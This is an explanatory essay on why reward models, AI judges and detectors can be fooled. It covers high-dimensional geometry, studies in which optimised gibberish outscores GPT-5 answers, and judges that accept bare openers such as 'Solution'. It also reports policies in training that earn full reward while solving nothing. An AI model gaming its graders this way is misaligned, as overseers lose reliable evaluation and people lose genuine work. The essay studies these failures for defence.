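A different explanation for these attacks starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If you toss 100 coins, the number of heads will almost always be within 15 of 50, so you can nearly always get down to 50 heads or fewer by turning over at most 15 coins, or 15% of them. With 10,000 coins, the number will almost always be within 150 of 5,000, so you may have to turn over 150 coins, but that is only 1.5% of them.

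In a space with many independent dimensions, any set that fills half the space is relatively close to nearly every point, whatever the set's shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier labels less than half of all possible images "cat", the images it labels as something else fill more than half the space, so nearly every point is close to one of them. If pictures of real cats were spread evenly through the space, a relatively small change would be enough to make the classifier mislabel most of them.

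Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a bound for images with $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. Take a random image from a category $c$ to which the classifier assigns at most half the space. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a change of length at most $\varepsilon$ would make it do so, is at least

$$1 - U_c \, \frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The length $\varepsilon$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $U_c$ measures how tightly the category's images cluster. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the space of all possible images, and larger if they are concentrated in part of that space.

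For example, suppose the attacker changes each input by 1% of its range and $U_c$ is 1. With 3,072 inputs, the bound is about 89%. With 196,608 inputs, the number in a 256×256 colour image, fewer than one image in $10^{28}$ would be safe.

However, images with $U_c = 1$ would look like coloured static. Real photographs are much more clustered, and Shafahi and colleagues concluded that this matters more than the number of inputs. They compared CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits enlarged to almost the same number of inputs. The photographs, which vary in more complicated ways, were far easier to attack. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that natural images might all lie near the centre of a high-dimensional region, even though most points in the region lie near its boundary.

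The bound is also about pushing an image out of its category, whereas exploiting a reward source means pushing a worthless input into the category that earns reward. If the detector rewards only a tiny part of the input space, the geometry doesn't guarantee that a small change can move a worthless input into that part. Shafahi and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers that can answer "don't know", since these may label only a small region of the input space. Giving no reward by default could therefore protect a detector even if it reads many inputs.

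Ordinary image classifiers don't have this protection. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random static and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a particular category, such as a cat. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one category vary along about ten by the same measure.

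Each search for images that a network would accept started from static. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted images that varied along fewer dimensions, and the search had to move further from the static to find them. Even for the most robust networks, the accepted images varied along an average of about 250 dimensions. But the two measurements are not independent, because images found close to the static will be almost as varied as the static itself.

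### The same images at four sizes

Copying pixels is an artificial way to add inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues reported a more realistic test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026). They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the subject stayed the same while the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 480,000.

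They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 categories, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 categories, and 17,411 AI-generated images that the network had to match to one of ten image generators. For each collection and size, they trained four types of network in four ways, for a total of 192 networks. A quarter of the networks had ordinary training and a quarter had adversarial training. The rest processed each image before classifying it, half by compressing it as a JPEG and half by removing noise with AI.

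The researchers then attacked each network by changing an image in small steps until the network misclassified it. They recorded the mean squared change per input needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. They also tested attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label, which is closer to exploiting a reward source. The table gives the results, in millionths, for the most robust network at each size, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1.

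| Images and attack | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seeds, any wrong label | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Seeds, chosen label | 2,550 | 332 | 160 | 97 |
| Food, any wrong label | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food, chosen label | 1,120 | 472 | 253 | 149 |
| AI images, any wrong label | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| AI images, chosen label | 246 | 85 | 16 | 13 |

For every collection, larger images needed less change per input. The typical change, calculated by taking square roots of the per-input figures, fell from 2.6% of an input's range to 0.7% for the seeds and from 0.8% to 0.2% for the AI-generated images.

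The effect was weaker than the square-root rule predicts. The largest images have 39 times as many inputs as the smallest, so the typical change needed at each pixel should have fallen by a factor of about 6, but it fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.7. This may be because most of the networks in the table had adversarial training, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found weakens the effect of size. Larger images made the networks easier to fool only in the sense that the attack was fainter at each pixel. The total length of the change rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6, because it was spread over so many more inputs.

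Choosing the wrong label increased the required change surprisingly little. Averaged over the possible labels, the squared change was about 2 to 4 times as large, or roughly 1.5 to 2 times the typical change per input. Even for the hardest label, the squared change was at most 6.5 times as large. These ratios generally fell as the seed and food images got larger, but for the AI-generated images they rose again at the largest size.

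Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved a version of the geometric argument for attacks that aim for a chosen label. The relative size of the change needed shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. The proof assumes that the classifier gives every label at least some fixed share of the input space, however many inputs there are. A detector that gives no reward by default could break this assumption, because the share of the input space it rewards could shrink rapidly as inputs are added.

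Real images break another of the theory's assumptions. The researchers enclosed each category's images in a box and measured how its volume changed with image size. To have enough images, they used smaller sizes and added flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies. For the seeds, the box's typical side fell from about 0.45 to 0.05 of an input's range as the images grew from 32×32 to 96×96. With clustering this tight, $U_c$ is so large that Shafahi's bound falls below zero and gives no information. (The version of the bound above includes a correction to the exponent by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.)

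The geometric theory therefore can't explain why larger images were easier to attack. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of real images or the design of neural networks. Their experiment suggests that the number of inputs a network reads is not the whole explanation. One of the four types of network resized every image to 224×224 pixels before reading it, so its input never changed size. With ordinary training on the food images, fooling it still took about 6.5 times less squared change at the largest image size than at the smallest. The larger images gave the attacker more pixels to adjust and contained more detail.

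### What carries over to text

A limit on the change to each input has no direct equivalent in text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. Shafahi and colleagues also give a version of their bound for attacks that replace a few inputs completely, which is closer to editing words. But meaningful text is such a tiny fraction of possible text that this bound would probably be uninformative too.

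Small gains also add up in reward models. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of independent contributions from each word, and the writer has two interchangeable words for every position. If the writer chooses at random, the score varies from answer to answer. Always choosing the higher-scoring word raises the score by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations of that variation for a 10-word answer, and about 5.6 for a 100-word answer. This gain grows with the square root of the length, as it did for the linear detector. Real reward models also respond to how words combine, so this is only a rough guide.

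A more important difference is that the text doesn't have to resemble a good answer. A policy in training can write anything, and it earns the reward even if the text wouldn't fool a person. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the equivalent for images by feeding random noise to classifiers of handwritten digits. One neural network gave a single digit a probability above 50% for 98% of the noise images, and a linear classifier did so for 60%. A third type, which responds only near a stored example, never did. All three read the same 784 inputs, so the difference came from how they treated unfamiliar images.

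A reward model has far more unfamiliar inputs to deal with. If a vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ possible answers of length $L$. With the vocabulary of 50,000 assumed earlier, there are 2.5 billion possible answers of two tokens, about $10^{470}$ of 100 tokens (the earlier figure), and about $10^{2350}$ of 500 tokens.

Suppose developers train a reward model on a million pairs, or two million answers. Even if the answers were all different and only two tokens long, they would cover less than 0.1% of the possible answers of that length. At 100 tokens, they would cover about one in $10^{464}$. Nearly all of the missing answers are gibberish, but the data would also miss nearly all the sensible ones. If a writer had only two reasonable choices for each token, there would still be about $10^{30}$ sensible answers of 100 tokens. Collecting more pairs can't close this gap, because a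 single extra token adds more possible answers than any dataset could contain.

A reward model can still score new, sensible answers accurately. Image classifiers also see almost none of the possible images in training, yet they are accurate on new photographs because these resemble the old ones. But a reward model's training pairs usually come from people or language models that were trying to answer the question, so they provide little evidence about how to score gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models probably accept vast numbers of gibberish sequences, as image classifiers accept static, though they did not test this.

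Even a tiny false positive rate would leave many exploits. If only one in $10^{100}$ gibberish texts of 100 tokens earned a high score, there would still be about $10^{370}$ high-scoring ones. Random typing would almost certainly never find one, so they would matter only to a searcher that could use the scores to guide its next attempt.

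## How easily are learned reward models and AI judges fooled?

A learned reward model may be safe to use even if it gives high scores to a vast number of nonsense texts, as long as no search method can find them. Researchers have tested this by attacking reward models and AI judges directly. Some tried a handful of fixed phrases, some trained a second language model on thousands of scores, and others used the reward model's own parameters to guide the search. An attack's success depends as much on the search method and the attacker's access to the model as on the target itself.

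### Scoring every one-token answer

Trying every possible input is the most thorough search, but it is feasible only for very short answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten openly available reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Nine of the ten were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

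Neither of the two models tested rewarded nonsense at this length, and their highest-scoring words were mostly sensible. A 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violent crimes. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "freedom" above "love" and ranked code fragments near the bottom.

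The rankings still contained errors. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and the researchers suspect that they appear too often among the rejected answers in the training data. Eight of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, although a word's frequency has little to do with whether it names something great. "Sonder", the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as your own, scored well as both the best thing ever and the worst.

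Longer answers have too many possibilities to try them all, so Christian and colleagues searched using the 2-billion-parameter model's gradients, which indicate how replacing a token would change the score. Putting asterisks around "LOVE", a common way to mark bold type, raised its score from about 4.6 to 9.0. That gain is about three times the standard deviation of the model's scores for single tokens. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring answers the search found included the words "This famous response WINS!"

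These answers are ungrammatical but still related to the question. The search covered only answers of about a sentence or less, so it doesn't show how a reward model would score a page of text.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched among much longer answers. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the ranking. They used reinforcement learning to train another language model, the attacker, to produce answers that the target would score higher. The attacker received only the scores, not the reward model's parameters or gradients.

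A language model normally writes readable text, which would have limited the search to answers that look reasonable, so the researchers put a fixed scrambling step between the attacking model and the reward model. The attacker wrote a response, the scrambling step replaced its tokens with others, and the reward model scored the result. The replacements came either from a random shuffle of the vocabulary or from looking up one model's token numbers in a different model's vocabulary. Training then changed the attacker's responses so that the scrambled text scored higher.

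The researchers trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. An attack succeeded if the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. As a control, they scored random sequences of 2,048 tokens. They repeated the experiment on a second reward model, based on Qwen3.

| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 |
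|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack, different vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker responded with repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. On average, the shuffled-vocabulary attack beat GPT-5 by about 26 points on the Llama-based model. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a lead of that size into odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

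The random tokens are the most important part of the experiment because they show that the reward model doesn't give high scores to text just because it is strange. None of the random sequences beat GPT-5 on the Llama-based model. Scrambling alone didn't produce the high scores either. Before training, responses scrambled with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The search was therefore essential, as the arithmetic in the previous section suggested.

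The attacker could learn even from responses that scored badly, because training reinforced any of the eight responses to a prompt that scored above the group's average. A response that scored −15 in a group averaging −18 was reinforced, although it scored far below any sensible answer. If the reward had been 1 for beating GPT-5 and 0 otherwise, most groups would have contained eight zeros, and the attacker would have learned nothing from them.

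The high scores didn't come from a short phrase that a filter could easily remove. Zhang and colleagues cut short the responses from the attack with different vocabularies and scored them again. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, but the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. The researchers suggest adding similar gibberish to the training data of future reward models.

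### Judges that accept "Solution"

Developers can tell an AI judge in plain language what to look for, which might make it harder to fool than a reward model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that screened 863 works on AI judges and security and reviewed 45 in detail. It describes a judge's verdict as depending on the answers it receives and the context around them, which includes the instructions, grading criteria, examples and prompt template. This context gives developers more control, but it also adds to what the judge reads. In one attack the survey lists, the attacker inserts instructions that cause the judge to choose a particular response.

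Much simpler inputs can also fool a judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs failed. They were training a policy to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and was instructed to output YES if the response matched the reference and NO if it didn't. The policy earned a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

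Early in the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. The policy had stopped solving the problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept approving. In one example, the task was to find how much money Ali has after receiving half of Leila's $100, and the reference answer was 71. Many strong judges accepted "Solution" as correct, though it contains no number.

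To find out how common the problem was, the researchers submitted each of ten strings as the response to about 18,000 questions from five test sets, three of them in mathematics. The strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the three openers above, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers any of the questions, so every YES was a false positive. The table shows the percentage of these responses that each judge accepted. The first four columns cover GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the last two cover all ten strings and all five test sets.

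| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | Average, all tests | Highest, all tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.0 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 24.4 | 21.1 | 40.1 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 23.1 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
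| General-Verifier | 53.4 | 0.7 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

These judges were available by mid-2025, so newer models may do better. They graded ordinary answers well, though. On 500 real responses, Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Good performance on ordinary answers is therefore little evidence that a judge will reject an answer consisting only of a colon.

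The errors also follow no obvious pattern. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, accepted a blank space as a correct answer to more than half of the GSM8K problems, but accepted a colon for fewer than 1%. GPT-4o made fewer errors on competition problems than on grade-school ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 made many more.

Whether a false positive rate is high enough to ruin training depends on how often the policy can solve the problems honestly. Suppose a policy solves 40% of a set of competition problems. With Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, answering "Solution" would earn a reward about 91% of the time on such problems, so the policy would earn more reward by not trying to solve them. With GPT-4o, the same answer would earn a reward only about 10% of the time, so solving problems would earn more reward overall. But on problems that the policy never solves, even a 10% chance of reward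 is better than none, and training could still reinforce the trick there.

### Larger judges and shorter prompts

Zhao and colleagues also compared seven versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that the rate of accepting worthless strings changed with size, but not in a consistent direction. The smallest version accepted the fewest, but its kappa with human graders was only 0.10, too low for a useful judge. The 1.5 and 3 billion versions accepted many more, the 7 and 14 billion versions did well on both measures, and the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

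In an early version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues suggested a reason for the rise at the largest sizes. A large model can often solve the question itself, so it may compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the policy's response, and output YES because those two match.

Removing the question from the prompt should prevent this, and on mathematics it did. The average false positive rate of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on high-school problems, and from 54% to 0% on competition problems. This directly supports premise 2, because the judge had the same capacity but less to read. But on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. A judge also needs to see many such questions to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

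Asking the judge to reason before answering was less reliable. The researchers had each judge reason its way to a verdict five times and used the majority verdict. The average false positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter version and rose from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

### The repaired judge

The researchers then trained a judge to reject empty openers. They started with 160,000 graded responses that an earlier team had used to train the judge Multi-sub RM from Qwen2.5 7B. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences usually introduce the solution without containing any of it, so the researchers labelled them all NO. They then trained the new judge, Master-RM, on the combined set, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

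The 7-billion-parameter version of Master-RM accepted the ten test strings 0.1% of the time on average, and never more than 2.9%. The larger version accepted them 0.8% of the time on average. The smaller version's kappa with human graders was 0.90, so the repair didn't make it reject good answers. Master-RM also learned more than a list of strings to reject, since none of the ten appeared in the additional training data.

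However, most of the improvement came before the repair. Training on the original 160,000 responses had already reduced the average false positive rate from 12.6% for plain Qwen2.5 7B to 1.1% for Multi-sub RM. The 20,000 openers removed most of the remaining false positives, including an 11.5% error rate for a blank space on the open-ended questions.

A low error rate on ten fixed strings is also much weaker evidence than a low error rate when someone searches for new ones. New ones are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to the English openers and tried six of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted the six 26% of the time on average, and one of them 50% of the time. An attacker who could train against Master-RM might find something unlike any opener, as Zhang and colleagues did with their reward models.

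### Grading a solution step by step

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, which should in principle make it harder to earn a reward with an empty response or a lucky guess. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on mathematics. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The third was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that looks for the first mistake. The total reward for a solution was the score of its last step with the Skywork models and its lowest step score with the Qwen model.

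They first tested the two larger models by editing existing solutions, without any search. Rewording a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in most cases, as it should. Inserting a false assumption should have lowered the score sharply. It lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, though many flawed solutions kept a high score, and the Skywork model's score by only 0.15. Removing the question entirely lowered the Qwen model's score by just 0.07, so its scores depended little on the question being solved.

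Next, the researchers used the models' gradients to find tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised up to 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions and then added the same tokens to eight others. For the small Skywork model, the average score of the new solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. The small changes may be noise because there were so few solutions, but the two larger models resisted an attacker who could see all their parameters.

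Finally, they trained a policy on competition problems, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems. When the researchers reworded its solutions to other problems without changing the mathematics, the average reward dropped from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

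The Qwen model had resisted the gradient attack, but within 100 training steps the policy was earning the maximum reward of 1.0 from it and solving none of the problems. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a model that looks for the first mistake had nothing to penalise. Zhao and colleagues had found that almost the same words fooled AI judges comparing a response with a reference answer.

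### An attacker that made things worse

Some attacks on AI judges fail. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had Claude models judge short Python programs without running them, then ran each program's tests to measure its true quality. In one experiment, an attacking language model wrote a program, saw the judge's score, and revised the program to raise that score. After four revisions, the average score had fallen from 0.68 to 0.57. The programs' true quality had also fallen, from 0.88 to 0.73, so the judge's scores correctly reflected the decline.

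In another experiment, the researchers told the attacker to write programs that looked right but were subtly wrong. Most of the programs turned out to work, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiment was a poor test of whether the judges could be fooled. The judges also tended to score programs lower than they deserved, which made it harder for a bad program to get a good score.

The researchers found more errors through ordinary sampling than through deliberate deception. They collected 32 honest attempts at each problem and picked the one that the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had overrated most. On average, the judge scored these attempts 0.53 too high. But finding them required knowing their true quality, so this shows only that the judge made serious errors within a small sample of honest work.

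A more realistic test is to let the judge choose the best attempt. Reddy M and Karmakar divided the true quality of the judge's choice by the true quality of the best attempt. For Haiku, this ratio fell from 0.84 with two attempts to 0.73 with 32, because larger pools contained more attempts that Haiku overrated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, the ratio fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance.

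The same effect distorts safety tests in which researchers try to make a language model produce harmful text, because an AI judge often decides whether they succeeded. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 responses that one AI judge had labelled harmful, and they rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a balanced subset, four other AI judges were on average slightly more accurate than a coin flip. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. Much of its apparent success came from the judge's false positives.

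The coin-flip result is not a good measure of these judges' overall accuracy, because the sample left out all the responses that the first judge had labeled safe, most of which were probably easy refusals. But someone who keeps sampling until a judge labels a response unsafe will end up with the sort of responses in this sample.

### What separates the attacks that work

Access to a model's parameters mattered less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues saw only scores, yet beat GPT-5's answers almost every time. Tiwari and colleagues had full access to two larger process reward models but barely raised the scores those models gave.

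The attacker's freedom to change the answer seems to matter more. In the gradient attack on the Qwen process reward model, the attacker could only add tokens to a flawed solution. The lowest step score determined the reward, so added tokens could not compensate for a step the model had scored as wrong. The policy being trained was scored by the same rule, but it could leave out the solution. In the gibberish attack, scrambling gave the attacker similar freedom because the text no longer had to be readable.

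Successful attackers also had many more attempts to learn from. Zhang and colleagues' attacker gave eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, so one pass through the training data would have produced 80,000 scores. Each training step also changed the attacker's parameters, so a trick that worked on one prompt became more likely on the others. The attacker that revised its Python programs had only four rounds of feedback on each program, and its parameters didn't change.

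An attacker can succeed with cruder feedback if the exploit is common. The policy that learned to write "Solution" received only a YES or NO each time. That was enough because language models often begin responses with such phrases and the judge accepted them for most questions, so training soon found one that worked. The gibberish was so rare that finding it took a graded score and a long series of improvements from −18.

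The failed attack on the Claude judges therefore shows that a capable judge can withstand a few rounds of revision by a model that writes ordinary code, but not that it would remain reliable as the reward in a long training run. Reddy M and Karmakar did carry out such a run, but with a much simpler reward model that scored surface features of the code. Over 400 training steps, the average score it gave rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the programs' true quality first rose to about 0.62 and then fell to 0.06.

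## Does a simpler detector resist attack better?

Premise 3, that a source with less capacity has fewer unintended responses, is partly true, because a function with few parameters can't contain many separate quirks. But one mistake in a simple function can affect an enormous number of inputs. For example, Reddy M and Karmakar's simple reward model scored only surface features of code, and it rewarded programs that hardly worked.

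### What a few readings can't separate

A detector that outputs $k$ yes-or-no readings can distinguish at most $2^k$ cases. With three readings, for sweet, bitter and hot, it can distinguish at most eight. Two berries that are both sweet, not bitter and not hot will earn the same reward even if one of them is poisonous. More reliable readings wouldn't help, because all three are already correct.

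A source that must give different rewards to $N$ kinds of situation therefore needs at least $\log_2 N$ readings. Ten readings could be enough for 1,000 kinds and 20 for a million, but only if each one separates situations that the others don't. A second sweet receptor that responded to the same molecules as the first would not help.

Many blind spots are harmless, such as a smoke alarm's inability to detect the date. But a learner under pressure to earn reward tends to exploit the harmful ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves this for a simplified agent, which puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. The proof assumes that quality has several interacting dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent optimises effectively with limited resources.

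The proof adapts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model of workers with several tasks. If an employer pays only for the tasks that are easy to measure, workers neglect the rest, and they can do so without deceiving anyone. An AI system can likewise neglect whatever its reward leaves out without finding a strange input. The result also covers learned reward models, since they too leave out some dimensions of quality.

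### Ten thousand weak clues

A detector can have all the information it needs and still be easy to fool. The first example in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) is a detector that has to guess a hidden label, either +1 or −1, from $n$ inputs. Each input matches the label with probability 0.51 and otherwise has the opposite sign. An attacker who knows the detector can then shift every input by up to 0.5.

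The obvious approach is to add up the inputs and check the sign of the total. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and the label is +1. Each input averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the sum averages 200. (The paper gives the average as 0.01, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) The standard deviation is about 1 for each input and about 100 for the sum. The sum is negative only when it falls two standard deviations below its average, which happens about 2% of the time.

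The attacker can lower every input by 0.5, which lowers the sum by 5,000, from about 200 to about −4,800, and makes the detector wrong essentially every time. Random shifts of up to 0.5 per input would raise the error rate only from about 2.3% to 2.7%.

A detector that reads only one input doesn't have this weakness. Lowering +1 by 0.5 leaves 0.5, which is still positive. The attacker can therefore never change the detector's output, but that output is wrong 49% of the time.

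A detector can be both accurate and robust if it rounds each input to +1 or −1, whichever is closer, before adding them up. An input of 0.5 goes back to +1 and −0.5 goes back to −1, so rounding undoes the attack. The table shows how often each kind of detector would be right, calculated from the probabilities above.

| Inputs read | Plain sum, no attack | Plain sum, under attack | Rounded sum, under attack |
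|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 51% |
| 25 | 54% | 1% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0% | 98% |

Nakkiran proved that every linear detector has a substantial error rate under this attack, so changing the weights in the sum wouldn't solve the problem. Among detectors that simply add up some of the inputs, those with the lowest error rates without an attack must have very high error rates under one.

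Coarse readings protected the detector, but having few readings left it barely able to detect anything. Biological detectors often have something like this protective coarseness. For example, the heat channel TRPV1 responds little to small changes at ordinary temperatures.

Rounding works only because a shift of 0.5 can't carry an input past zero. It would fail against an attacker who could shift each input by more than 1, or one who could replace some inputs outright. The second attacker would need to flip only about 100 of the 10,000 inputs, because each flip moves the sum by 2. A policy writing text is like the second attacker. Its tokens are already discrete, like rounded inputs, but it chooses every one of them.

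Rounding also makes the detector more complicated, because the result is no longer a plain weighted sum. So a detector can be coarse without being simple in the sense of premise 3. Contrary to that premise, Nakkiran concluded that robust detectors may need more capacity than ordinary ones.

The extra capacity in this example is only a rounding step, but in the second example it can be exponentially large. The second example is like a very hard puzzle with the answer pencilled faintly beside it. A simple detector can always be right by reading the pencil mark, but an attacker allowed only small changes can rub it out, and the detector would then have to solve the puzzle. Nakkiran acknowledges that puzzles this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, but the argument also works if the puzzle is merely too hard for a neural network of a given size.

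AI judges face a similar difficulty, except that the attacker fakes the clue instead of erasing it. The empty openers that fooled them are easily detected clues to quality, because real solutions often begin the same way. The judge has to check the mathematics to reject an opener when a wrong solution follows.

### Why fitting data robustly takes more parameters

Nakkiran's examples are artificial, but other researchers proved more general results. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) measures capacity by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three well-placed points into any two groups, but no set of four points can be separated in every way.

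Gao and colleagues considered $n$ examples, each with $d inputs and at least a certain distance from the others. A network fits the examples if it gives each one its correct label, and fits them robustly if it also gives that label to everything within a fixed distance of the example. Some networks can do ordinary fitting with a VC dimension of order $n \log n$, but the paper proved that robust fitting requires a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 47 million.

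This is a worst-case result because it requires the class of networks to be able to fit every possible set of labels, including random ones. Real labels usually follow patterns that take less capacity to learn.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They measured how steep a function is by its Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its output can change for each unit of change in its input. A small $L$ means that no small change to the input can have a large effect. They proved that if a function has $p$ parameters and fits $n$ noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow, then

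$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the function fits. Merely fitting the examples takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. With a quarter as many parameters, the function has to be at least twice as steep.

The proof relies on the concentration of measure described earlier, and its main steps are as follows:

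1. In the high-dimensional distributions that the theorem covers, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost every input.
2. Any one smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match $n$ random labels. The probability is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A class with more parameters contains more functions, and so has more chances to match. With $p$ parameters there are about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, again leaving out logarithmic factors.
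4. One of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

Bubeck and Sellke also applied their law to real images, though they call these estimates highly speculative. Images of handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so they used an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Under the law, a robust network would then need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had at most 1 billion.

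Later work made the law look less universal. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the assumption about how the data are distributed and got a weaker bound, $\sqrt{n/p}$. If that bound is the true limit, about $n$ parameters could be enough to fit some data smoothly.

In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small image networks with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters. Larger networks generally did better under attack, but the benefit levelled off and some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Part of the benefit came from larger networks being more accurate even without an attack, since the trend weakened when Borji divided each network's results under attack by its ordinary accuracy.

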